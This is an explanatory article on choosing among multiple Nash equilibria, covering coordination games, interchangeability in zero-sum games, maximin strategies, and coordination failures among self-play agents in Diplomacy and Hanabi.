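# Choosing among several Nash equilibria: selection theories, focal points and communication

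## Games with more than one equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result also depends on what others choose. Its central concept, the Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. John Nash introduced the concept in 1950 and proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium. Many games have more than one, and the concept alone doesn't determine which strategy each player should choose. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the drivers will collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right, even though each has chosen a strategy that belongs to an equilibrium.

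Equilibrium selection is the attempt to explain or prescribe which of several equilibria players will or should reach. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten built a formal theory intended to identify one equilibrium in every game. Other writers have looked beyond the payoffs to options that stand out, conversation before play, and signals that all the players can see.

### Strategies, payoffs and best replies

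A game consists of players, a set of options for each, and a payoff for each player at every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome, all things considered, so a generous player's payoffs already include concern for the others. Under uncertainty, players try to maximize their expected payoff, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. In the games below, players choose at the same time, and nothing can force them to keep a promise.

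A pure strategy is one definite option. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over the options. A strategy is a best reply if no other strategy would earn its player more against what the others are doing. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium as a combination in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the rest. For two players, let u₁(s₁, s₂) and u₂(s₁, s₂) stand for their expected payoffs when the first uses strategy s₁ and the second s₂. The pair (s₁, s₂) is an equilibrium if

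u₁(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₁(t₁, s₂) for every alternative t₁, and
u₂(s₁, s₂) ≥ u₂(s₁, t₂) for every alternative t₂.

If every alternative is strictly worse for the player who switches to it, the equilibrium is strict.

In a mixed equilibrium, a player puts positive probability on an option only if it is a best reply, since otherwise moving that probability to a better option would raise the player's expected payoff. A player who mixes between two options must therefore expect the same payoff from both. Only the opponent's probabilities can make the two payoffs equal, so mixed equilibria are easy to find by solving for those probabilities.

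### Three games

Two friends agreed to meet at noon but forgot to say where. The station and the library would suit them equally well. In this table and the next two, the first player chooses the row and the second chooses the column. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | Station | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Library | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meeting at the station and meeting at the library are both strict equilibria. Tossing a coin is also an equilibrium if both friends do it, but they then meet only half the time. Nash's 1951 paper contains a harsher version, in which each player gets 1 if they match and −10 if they do not. Nash labelled it "unsolvable" because a strategy from one of its equilibria does not form an equilibrium with a strategy from another.

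The stag hunt goes back to a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. The payoffs below come from Robert Aumann's *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990).

| | Stag | Rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter whose partner hunts stag gets 9 by hunting stag too and 8 by hunting rabbits. If the partner hunts rabbits, hunting stag yields 0 and hunting rabbits yields 7. The game therefore has two strict equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt rabbits. To find the mixed equilibrium, let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 9p, and hunting rabbits has one of 8p + 7(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 7/8. If each hunter hunts stag with probability 7/8, neither can gain by changing strategy, and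 each has an expected payoff of 7.875.

In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms contrasts this game with the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so two rational players end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In the stag hunt, a rational hunter may hunt stag or hare, depending on what they believe about their partner.

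In the battle of the sexes, which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced in 1957, two people want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. The first prefers the ballet and the second a boxing match.

| | Ballet | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Ballet | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Boxing | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both going to the ballet is a strict equilibrium because either player would do worse by going to boxing alone, even though the second player would prefer that both went to boxing. The same holds for boxing, with the roles reversed. For the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability that the second player goes to the ballet. The first player expects 2q from the ballet and 1 − q from boxing, and these are equal when q = 1/3. The second player must therefore pick boxing, their own favorite, with probability 2/3. By the same calculation, the first player must pick the ballet with probability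 2/3.

They then meet at the ballet with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 and at the boxing match with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, so they meet 4/9 of the time. Another 4/9 of the time, each goes alone to their own favorite event, and the remaining 1/9 of the time, each goes alone to the other's favorite. Each player's expected payoff is 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3, which is less than the 1 that the less favored player gets in either pure equilibrium.

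A player in a mixed equilibrium has no reason to stick to the probabilities, as van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic Equilibrium*. Each option gives the player the same expected payoff, and randomizing only keeps the other player indifferent. Van Damme prefers an interpretation that Harsanyi proposed in 1973, in which players don't need to randomize. Each player has a little private information about their own tastes and chooses a definite action, and the probabilities describe the other player's uncertainty about that choice. Mixed equilibria are common in games with several pure ones, because almost every finite game has an odd number of equilibria, and such a game with k pure equilibria has at least k − 1 mixed ones.

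### Nash's argument for equilibrium

Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis gives two explanations of why players should reach an equilibrium. In the first, large populations play the game repeatedly and drift toward strategies that have earned high payoffs, without much reasoning. The second, which runs into trouble when a game has more than one equilibrium, concerns rational players who face the game once. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reproduces the passage, which Nash never published elsewhere.

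Nash began from the principle that "a rational prediction should be unique" and that the players can work it out for themselves. Suppose two rational players both know the one correct prediction of their strategies. If either player's predicted strategy were not a best reply to the other's, that player would do something else, and the prediction would be false. A prediction that remains true when the players know it must therefore be an equilibrium.

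The argument is sound, but it assumes that a unique prediction exists and shows only what that prediction must look like. Luce and Raiffa's later version, quoted in van Damme's *Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (1991), states the assumption explicitly: if the theory is to lead to one choice of strategy for each player, and if knowing the theory is to give no one a reason to depart from it, then those strategies must be in equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, "both go to the ballet", "both go to the boxing match" and the mixed equilibrium all meet this requirement. A player who accepts Nash's reasoning learns that the correct prediction, if there is one, is among these three, but still does not know where to go.

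One example in Nash's 1951 paper resembles a battle of the sexes with penalties for failing to match. The players get (1, 2) at one pure equilibrium and (2, 1) at the other, and each loses either 1 or 4 if they fail to match. Nash again called the game unsolvable, but added that "empirical tests show a tendency toward" the equilibrium that pays (1, 2). The paper does not describe the tests. At the 1994 seminar, van Damme suggested that one reason for the tendency is that this equilibrium is the less risky of the two. Harsanyi and Selten had already made this idea precise as risk dominance in their 1988 book.

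### What common knowledge of rationality permits

Perhaps the players can get further by reasoning more carefully about each other. Judging how far requires the concept of common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing the fact. Suppose the library in the meeting game has closed for the day, and each friend hears of it privately. Both know, but neither knows that the other does, so each may still walk to the library in case the other is waiting there. If the first friend then sees the second reading the notice on the door, the first knows that the second knows, but the second still doesn't know whether the first does. An announcement to both of them in the same room makes the closure common knowledge at once, because each sees the other hear it.

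Suppose it is common knowledge what the payoffs are and that both players are rational, meaning that each forms beliefs about the other and chooses a best reply to them. In 1984, Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out which strategies remain possible under these assumptions alone, and called them rationalizable. To find them, one deletes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief about the other player, then repeats this in the smaller game until no more can be deleted.

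The procedure can delete options that survive the first round. Suppose each stag hunter has two further options: staying asleep in camp, which yields 5 whatever the other does, and robbing the other's tent, which yields 10 if the other is asleep and 0 otherwise. Against either of these options, hunting rabbits yields 7 and hunting stag yields 0. The first round deletes sleeping, because hunting rabbits always yields at least 7. Robbery survives that round because it is the best reply to sleeping. But a hunter who knows that the other is rational knows that the other will not be asleep, so the second round deletes robbery. Each further round of deletion would require one more level of knowledge about rationality.

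This leaves the original stag hunt, where the procedure stops because stag is a best reply to stag and rabbits are a best reply to rabbits. Each place in the meeting game and each event in the battle of the sexes is likewise a best reply to itself. Every pure strategy in the three games belongs to some equilibrium, so some belief always justifies it, and a further belief justifies ascribing that belief to the other player.

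Rationalizability therefore allows every cell of every table, including those where the players fail to coordinate. The first hunter may go for the stag, expecting the second to do so and to expect the same of the first. The second may go for rabbits, based on an equally coherent chain of expectations. The first then gets nothing and the second gets 8, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Van Damme observes that a Nash equilibrium requires "common and correct conjectures" about what each player will do, and common knowledge of rationality does not provide them.

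### Why refinements do not help

Game theorists have also tried to shorten the list of equilibria by removing the fragile ones. In a simple example from Nash, two players each choose a or b, and each gets 1 if both choose a; otherwise both get 0. "Both choose b" is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone still gets 0. But if there is any chance that the other player will choose a, choosing a is better. Selten's trembling-hand perfection (1975) excludes such fragile equilibria by admitting only those that are limits of equilibria in games where players make rare mistakes. Other refinements exclude equilibria that rest on threats no one would carry out.

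None of this rules out a strict equilibrium. At the stag equilibrium, a hunter who deviates alone drops from 9 to 8, and stag remains the best reply as long as the partner goes for rabbits less than one time in eight. At the rabbit equilibrium, deviating alone lowers the hunter's payoff by 7, which leaves more room for error. In a finite game, every deviation from a strict equilibrium lowers the deviator's payoff by a definite amount, so a small enough tremor in behavior or payoffs cannot make deviating worthwhile. Van Damme, surveying the refinements proposed up to 1994, concluded that any strict equilibrium passes all of them. Mixed equilibria are less secure. Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet's persistent equilibrium, a refinement from 1984, eliminates the mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes but keeps both pure ones, so the couple still does not know where to go.

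### Miscoordination and coordination failure

Players can do badly in these games in two ways. Miscoordination means that they act on different equilibria, and the result is usually not an equilibrium. For example, one hunter waits for the stag while the other chases rabbits, or one friend goes to the station and the other to the library. At least one of them regrets the choice on learning what the other did. Coordination failure means that the players settle on an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another one. If both hunters chase rabbits, each has predicted the other correctly and neither would gain by switching alone, but each gets 7 instead of the 9 they would get by hunting the stag together.

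In the meeting game and the battle of the sexes, no pure equilibrium is worse for both players than the other, so the pure equilibria allow miscoordination but not coordination failure. The mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes involves both. It is a coordination failure because each player's expected payoff is 2/3, which is worse for both than either pure equilibrium, and the payoff is that low because the players miscoordinate with probability 5/9.

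*When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports a laboratory stag hunt at the University of Manchester. In the sessions without communication, 40 volunteers each played ten rounds for money, with a new partner every time, for 200 plays in all. Only 11 plays ended at the better equilibrium. In 135, both partners took the safe option, which is the worse equilibrium, and in the other 54 they chose differently.

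## When equilibrium strategies can be combined and when they cannot

In the stag hunt and the battle of the sexes, players can do badly by choosing strategies from different equilibria. This does no harm in two-player zero-sum games, where the payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so that one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of such a game. The equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

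### The proof for two-player zero-sum games

Let u(s₁, s₂) be the first player's expected payoff. The second player's is −u(s₁, s₂), so the first wants u to be high and the second wants it to be low. Take any two equilibria, (s₁, s₂) and (t₁, t₂). Then

u(s₁, s₂) ≥ u(t₁, s₂) ≥ u(t₁, t₂) ≥ u(s₁, t₂) ≥ u(s₁, s₂).

The first and third inequalities hold because s₁ is a best reply to s₂, and t₁ to t₂. The second player's best reply makes u as small as possible, so the second and fourth hold because t₂ is a best reply to t₁, and s₂ to s₁. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Both equilibria therefore give the first player the same payoff, v, called the value of the game.

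The pair (s₁, t₂) is also an equilibrium. The first player can get at most v against t₂, and s₁ yields v. The second player cannot hold the first below v against s₁, and t₂ limits the first player to exactly v. Each strategy is therefore a best reply to the other. The same argument works for (t₁, s₂).

An equilibrium strategy is also safe against opponents who are not playing any equilibrium. Since s₂ is the most damaging reply to s₁, playing s₁ guarantees the first player at least v. No strategy can guarantee more, because the second player can hold the first to v by playing s₂. A player can therefore compute any equilibrium strategy and use it without knowing which equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

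The table below shows the first player's payoffs in a zero-sum game with several equilibria. The second player's payoffs are the negatives of these.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Middle | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Bottom | 2 | 3 | 2 |

All four corners are equilibria, and so is any mixture of Top and Bottom against any mixture of Left and Right. Suppose the first player has found the equilibrium at Top and Left, while the second has found the one at Bottom and Right. They end up at Top and Right, which is another equilibrium with a payoff of 2. If the second player mistakenly chooses Center, the first gets 4 from Top or 3 from Bottom. Middle would have given the first player 5, but it gives only 1 or 0 if the second player doesn't choose Center.

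### Solvable and unsolvable games

In the stag hunt, the last inequality in the chain fails. Let s stand for hunting stag and t for hunting rabbits. The first hunter's payoffs along the chain are 9, 8, 7 and 0, and the last inequality would require 0 to be at least 9. The partner's best reply to stag is also stag, which helps the first hunter. Combining strategies from different pure equilibria leads to miscoordination here, as it does in the battle of the sexes.

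If a two-player game has two strict equilibria, combining one player's strategy from the first with the other player's strategy from the second never gives an equilibrium. In a strict equilibrium (t₁, t₂), t₁ is the only best reply to t₂, so no other strategy of the first player can form an equilibrium with t₂. Equilibrium strategies in a two-player zero-sum game can always be combined, so such a game has at most one strict equilibrium.

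Nash called a game solvable if all its equilibria are interchangeable, and he defined its solution as the whole set of equilibria. Some of his examples are unsolvable because their equilibria are not interchangeable. For such games, he defined a sub-solution as a set of interchangeable equilibria to which no other equilibrium can be added. Every game has at least one sub-solution, but the battle of the sexes has three, each containing a single equilibrium.

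Even in a solvable game, the players may care a lot about which equilibrium they reach. In one of Nash's examples, each player's choice determines only the other player's payoff, which is either 1 or 0. Neither player can gain by switching strategies, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium and the game is solvable. Yet both players get 1 in one equilibrium and 0 in another.

Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) uses a different standard, which first discards any equilibrium that is worse for both players than some other outcome of the game. The game has a "solution in the strict sense" if at least one equilibrium remains, all the remaining equilibria are interchangeable, and each player gets the same payoff in all of them. The battle of the sexes has no such solution, because both pure equilibria survive and they are not interchangeable. The stag hunt has one, because only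 the stag equilibrium survives. But a hunter who doubts that the partner will also discard the rabbit equilibrium still has a reason to hunt rabbits.

### Two-player games that keep all or part of the guarantee

The payoffs do not have to add up to zero. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves every best reply unchanged. Luce and Raiffa used this fact to treat strictly competitive games as zero-sum. In these games, the players rank all outcomes in opposite orders. *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves that they can be treated this way as long as the players' rankings are also opposed for mixed strategies.

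Kats and Thisse introduced unilaterally competitive games in 1992. These games satisfy a weaker condition, that a player who changes strategy alone gains exactly when the change hurts the other. The prisoner's dilemma is an example, even though both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. Each link in the chain of inequalities changes only one player's strategy, so the whole proof still works with two players. The equilibria are interchangeable and all give each player the same payoff, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees its player at least that payoff.

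Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, identified a class that keeps only interchangeability. A game belongs to it if there are positive numbers α and β such that

α·u₁(s₁, s₂) + β·u₂(s₁, s₂) = r(s₁) + c(s₂),

where r depends only on the first player's strategy and c only on the second's. To see why this is enough, subtract c(s₂) from α·u₁. The first player has no influence over c, so the subtraction does not affect which strategies are best replies. For the same reason, one can subtract r(s₁) from β·u₂. The new payoffs add up to zero, and the new game has the same equilibria as the old one, so those equilibria are interchangeable.

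A quick test for a game with two options each is to add, for each player, the payoffs in the two cells where the players match and subtract the payoffs in the other two. The terms r and c cancel out, so α times the first player's result plus β times the second's must be zero. Both players' results are 9 + 7 − 0 − 8 = 8 in the stag hunt and 3 in the battle of the sexes. Since α and β are positive, the sum is positive in both games, so neither game meets this condition.

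In strategically zero-sum games, the rest of the guarantee can fail. In the three-by-three game above, suppose the first player receives a bonus of 3 whenever the second chooses Left. The equilibria stay the same, but Top now gives the first player 5 against Left and 2 against Right, and the second player has no reason to prefer either. If the first player also loses 10 whenever the second chooses Center, Top yields −6 when the second player makes that mistake.

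Some games outside all these classes still have interchangeable equilibria. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) studies a defender who decides which targets to protect and an attacker who chooses one to attack. Protecting the attacked target helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but the two may value the targets quite differently. The paper proves that the equilibria are interchangeable by replacing the defender's payoffs with the negatives of the attacker's and adjusting the attacker's probabilities to compensate. Each equilibrium of the original game then corresponds to an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, where equilibria are always interchangeable.

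The attacker gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of a security game, but the defender's payoff can differ. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, the defender's only equilibrium strategy is to protect the first of two targets, which makes the attacker indifferent between them. The defender gets 1 in the equilibrium where the attacker always chooses the first target, but 2/3 in another where the attacker chooses it two-thirds of the time.

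### Three or more players

With three players, requiring the payoffs to add up to zero rules out very little. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* that adding a dummy player can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. For example, add a bystander to the stag hunt who makes no choices and loses whatever the hunters gain. The bystander loses 18 if both hunt stag, 14 if both hunt rabbits, and 8 if they choose differently. The payoffs now add up to zero, but the hunters face the same problem as before.

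Brown and Sandholm also give an example in which all the players make choices. Each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. The players are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced. They remain evenly spaced if they all rotate by the same amount, so there are infinitely many equilibria.

Suppose three players separately work out where to stand on a ring marked like a clock. The first finds an equilibrium at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock and goes to 12. The second finds one at 1, 5 and 9 and goes to 1. The third finds one at 3, 7 and 11 and goes to 11. Each has chosen a point from an equilibrium, but all three are crowded together at the top of the ring.

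In the original version of this game, described in *The Lemonade Stand Game Competition* (Zinkevich, Bowling and Wunder, 2011), three lemonade sellers choose among twelve places around an island. If they choose different places, each earns the sum of the distances to the nearest seller on each side. The three sellers' earnings always total 24, so subtracting 8 from each makes the game zero-sum. Even spacing is an equilibrium that pays 8 each, but uneven arrangements can also be equilibria. In the crowded arrangement, the seller at 12 o'clock earns 2 and the other two earn 11 each.

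The two-player proof relied on the opponent's best reply also being the one that hurts the player most. Here, neither of the other sellers is trying to hurt the one in the middle. Each has chosen a location that would make sense if the others were following the same pattern, and the middle seller loses because the three are not all following the same one.

Strategies from different equilibria cannot always be combined when there are more than two players, even if every pair plays a zero-sum game. In a polymatrix game, each player chooses one strategy and uses it in separate two-player games against several others, and the payoff is the sum of the results. *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, by Cai, Candogan and colleagues, gives an example with three players, each of whom shows heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if their coins match and loses a point if they differ. The second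 plays the same game against the third, and the third against the first. All heads and all tails are both equilibria, because each player gets 0 and would still get 0 after switching alone. But if the first player follows the all-tails equilibrium and the others follow the all-heads one, the third player gets −2 and could get +2 by switching.

### When strategies learned by self-play are safe

The same problem arises for programs that learn by self-play, that is, by playing against copies of themselves. Two separately trained programs may each have learned a strategy that works well only with its own training partners. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, look for conditions under which a learned strategy remains safe against new opponents. They measure the danger by a strategy's vulnerability, which is its payoff against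 the training strategies minus its payoff against the worst possible new ones:

Vulᵢ(s) = uᵢ(s) − min uᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ).

Here sᵢ is player i's strategy, and the minimum is over all the strategies s′₋ᵢ that the other players might use, provided they choose independently.

Self-play can also correlate the players' choices through their shared training history. A program loses this correlation when it meets new opponents. The first condition is that the game be close to a polymatrix game in which each pair's payoffs have a constant sum. Cai and colleagues proved that in an exact game of this kind, the players' separate strategies still form a Nash equilibrium, so losing the correlation does no harm.

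That equilibrium may still be vulnerable, as another of MacQueen and Wright's examples shows. One player can relax or defend, while two others can each attack either the first player or each other. It is an equilibrium for the first player to relax while the other two attack each other. If only one of them switched to attacking the first player, that attacker's gain would only cancel its loss from being open to attack. If both switched, the first player would lose twice the value of a successful attack.

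The second condition, subgame stability, excludes such cases. It requires that when the whole group is in equilibrium, each pair of players also be nearly in equilibrium in the game between just the two of them. The relaxing player's strategy fails this requirement because either opponent would attack if it faced the relaxing player alone.

Let δ be the largest difference between a payoff in the actual game and the same payoff in the polymatrix game. Let γ be the most that any player could gain by switching in one of the two-player games. With n players, the vulnerability of a learned strategy is then at most

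(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

Each of the n − 1 opponents can lower the player's payoff by at most γ. The approximation can add an error of δ to the payoff in training and another δ to the payoff against new opponents. An equilibrium of the actual game may be only an approximate equilibrium of the polymatrix game, so the bound holds only if the stability condition also covers approximate equilibria of the polymatrix game.

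Many games do not satisfy these conditions everywhere, so MacQueen and Wright prove a version that requires them only for the strategies that self-play produces. This version gives the same bound, but only against opponents who also learned by self-play.

They tested this version on a three-player form of Leduc poker, a small game with eight cards and two rounds of betting. They trained strategies from many different starting points and searched for a polymatrix game that fitted them. δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. The bounds were 1.89 to 3.05 times the greatest vulnerability they found when they played the learned strategies against each other. They conjecture that the same structure explains the success of self-play in multiplayer Texas hold 'em, which is too large to check directly. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which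 separately trained programs often develop incompatible conventions, δ and γ were much higher.

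## What it costs to play for the wrong equilibrium

In two-player zero-sum games and a few related classes, equilibria are interchangeable, so players who follow different equilibria still end up at one. In other games, a player who follows one equilibrium while the others follow another can lose a little or nearly everything, depending on the payoffs. The payoffs also determine how sure a player needs to be that the others will follow the same equilibrium before taking that risk.

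### Losses in the running examples

Someone who hunts stag while the partner hunts rabbits gets 0, when hunting rabbits would have paid 7. The opposite mistake is cheap: someone who hunts rabbits while the partner hunts stag gets 8 instead of 9. Let p be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Choosing stag over rabbits then gains 1 with probability p and loses 7 with probability 1 − p, so it pays only if

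p > 7(1 − p), which means p > 7/8.

A hunter who is 80% sure that the partner will hunt stag should still hunt rabbits, because the expected payoff is 7.8 for rabbits and 7.2 for stag. In the Manchester experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, players took the risky option 76 times, but their partner did the same in only 22 of those cases (29%).

In the battle of the sexes, each player does better at their own favorite event whenever the other goes there with probability above 1/3. If each thinks the other is equally likely to choose either event, both go to their own favorites and get 0. Either could have got 1 by going to the other's favorite instead, but if both had done that, they would again have got 0.

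The meeting game gets harder with more places and more people. Suppose k friends choose independently and at random among n equally good places, and the meeting succeeds only if all of them turn up at the same one. Wherever the first friend goes, each of the other k − 1 goes there too with probability 1/n. The chance of success is therefore

(1/n)^(k−1).

With ten places, two friends succeed one time in ten and four friends one time in a thousand.

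Players can sometimes coordinate more reliably by aiming for an equilibrium that pays slightly less. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes two strangers who must each pull one of ten levers, and who both get 1 if they pull the same one. If the levers are indistinguishable, each stranger expects 0.1. If one lever pays only 0.9, strangers who choose at random among the other nine each expect 1/9, or about 0.11, while strangers who both pull the 0.9 lever get 0.9 for certain.

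### Playing for a guarantee

The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if the other person also sees the reason to choose it. A player can use a maximin strategy without predicting what the opponent will do. The player works out the lowest expected payoff each strategy could yield and picks the strategy with the highest minimum. In the stag hunt, hunting rabbits guarantees 7 and hunting stag guarantees 0, so the maximin strategy is to hunt rabbits.

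Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give an example in which caution means giving up a higher possible payoff but is still sensible. Two partners each choose one of three options and always receive the same payoff. They get 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second. If either chooses the third, both get 1. In a large population divided equally between the first two options, the average payoff is 0, so the third option is better.

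In two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy. In other games the two can differ, and sometimes the equilibrium strategy is riskier without any compensating benefit. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler discussed a game of this kind in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972). The version below, from Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), is strategically equivalent to theirs.

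| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| Bottom | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the first player chooses Top with probability 3/4 and the second chooses Left with probability 1/2. Their expected payoffs are 3 and 4. But the first player can guarantee the same expected payoff of 3 by choosing Top with probability 1/2, which yields (5 + 1)/2 against either column. The equilibrium strategy yields 4 against Left but only 2 against Right. The second player can also guarantee 4 by choosing Left with probability 1/4, while the equilibrium strategy yields 7 against Bottom but only 3 against Top.

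The first player's equilibrium and maximin strategies differ because they depend on different payoffs. The equilibrium probabilities have to make the second player indifferent, so they depend only on the second player's payoffs, while the maximin probabilities depend only on the first player's payoffs.

The mixed equilibrium of the battle of the sexes has the same defect. It gives the first player an expected payoff of 2/3, but going to the ballet with probability 1/3 guarantees that same expected payoff whatever the second player does. The equilibrium strategy, going to the ballet with probability 2/3, yields an expected payoff of only 1/3 if the second player goes to the boxing match.

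According to Ismail, Harsanyi argued in 1966 that players should use their maximin strategies in such games. Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend, but thought the maximin strategies seemed preferable.

One objection is that this advice cannot correctly predict what both players will do. If the second player expects Top and Bottom with equal probability, Left yields 7 and Right only 3, so the second player should always choose Left. The first player should then always choose Top. The advice therefore fails Nash's requirement that a prediction remain true when the players know it. A cautious player can reply that the guarantee was never a prediction. If the second player switches to Left, the first still gets 3 and has only missed a chance to get 5.

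Ismail objects that an irrelevant option can ruin the maximin strategy. Suppose each player can also choose "trick", which always gives that player 0 and leaves an opponent who chose one of the old options with slightly less than 0. The old options no longer guarantee even 0, so trick becomes the maximin strategy. If both players follow it, they get 0 instead of 3 and 4. The old equilibrium survives, because a player who switched to trick would get 0 instead of 3 or 4. Ismail proposes that players should guard only against changes of strategy that would benefit the opponent. Under this rule, the original maximin strategies keep their guarantees of 3 and 4.

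A player therefore needs evidence about the other player, such as an agreement, past behavior or a custom, to justify an equilibrium strategy. With that evidence, maximin can be too cautious. A hunter who is 95% sure that the partner will hunt stag gives up 0.6 on average by hunting rabbits. In the battle of the sexes, a player who knows that the other always insists can get 1 by giving way, more than the 2/3 that maximin guarantees. In Aumann and Maschler's game, though, a player who is certain that the opponent will play the equilibrium still has no reason to prefer the equilibrium strategy, because every strategy then has the same expected payoff.

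### Diplomacy without messages

Programs that learn by self-play make it possible to measure these losses, because researchers can give a trained program new partners.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centers. All players reveal their orders at the same time. A unit can support another unit's attack, but only if the supporting order exactly matches the attack. Players therefore have to coordinate with temporary allies, but in the "no-press" version they cannot exchange messages.

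In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA on this version without data from human games. On each turn, DORA selects a limited set of candidate orders for every player and computes an approximate equilibrium among them. It learns from the results and searches for better orders outside that set.

The method was first tested on a two-player, zero-sum version of the game, where DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. It was still far from an exact equilibrium, since a program trained to exploit it won about 90% of the time. Equilibria are interchangeable in a two-player zero-sum game, so these losses must come from flaws in DORA's play, not from a clash between two equilibria.

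In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program among six copies of another. If all seven played equally well and were compatible, each would average one-seventh of the points, or 14.3%. SearchBot in the table below is an earlier program that learned from human games.

| One copy of | Among six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
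| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The first result alone could mean that DORA was the weaker player, but SearchBot did even worse among copies of DORA. The two versions of DORA also did badly against each other, although they came from the same method and differed only in the random numbers used in training. One may have been somewhat stronger, but that cannot explain why both scored far below 14.3%. They had most likely learned different equilibria.

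Bakhtin and colleagues also trained a program that started from human games, then improved through self-play. It scored 36.3% among six SearchBots but only 3.2% among six copies of DORA. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* (2022) describes how to keep self-play compatible with people by penalizing a program for deviating too far from a model that imitates human play.

### Hanabi and Other-Play

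In Hanabi, a team of players tries to build five stacks of cards, one of each color, in order from 1 to 5. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they can use a limited number of hints to point out the colors or numbers in a teammate's hand. The maximum score is 25. Good teams give hints extra meanings, which can differ from team to team.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and random seed. Each pair of agents trained by the same method then played 10,000 games.

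| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents trained by ordinary self-play were nearly perfect with their own partners but almost useless when paired with other agents. In one of these new pairs, the first agent used a hint about a particular color to mean "discard your first card", while the second took it to mean "play your second card".

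Other-Play prevents such codes by shuffling the color names separately for each agent during training. The rules are the same for every color, so shuffling does not change the game. But a code that gives blue a special meaning stops working when one agent's blue is the other's red. In the lever game, training with shuffled labels leads agents to choose the 0.9 lever, the only one that remains distinct after shuffling. In the card-prediction task, agents predict whether their own cards are playable, which also makes them rely less on private codes.

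Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with an ordinary self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

### Separating a mismatch from weak play

The usual way to measure a mismatch is to compare self-play with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. For a two-player game, let J(A₁, B₂) be the team's average score when agent A takes the first seat and agent B the second. The cross-play score of A and B is

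XP(A, B) = ½[J(A₁, B₂) + J(B₁, A₂)].

The gap between average self-play and average cross-play scores indicates how much the agents depend on the partners they trained with. For agents trained by ordinary self-play in Hanabi, the gap was more than 21 points out of 25.

A small gap between self-play and cross-play scores does not show that agents play well, because agents that score equally badly in both have no gap. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trained agents to interpret a partner's past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so that the moves carried no hidden messages. In three-player Hanabi, these agents scored 20.52 in self-play and 20.41 in cross-play, while Other-Play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. The new method nearly eliminated the gap, but its agents scored about 3.5 points lower than Other-Play agents with familiar partners.

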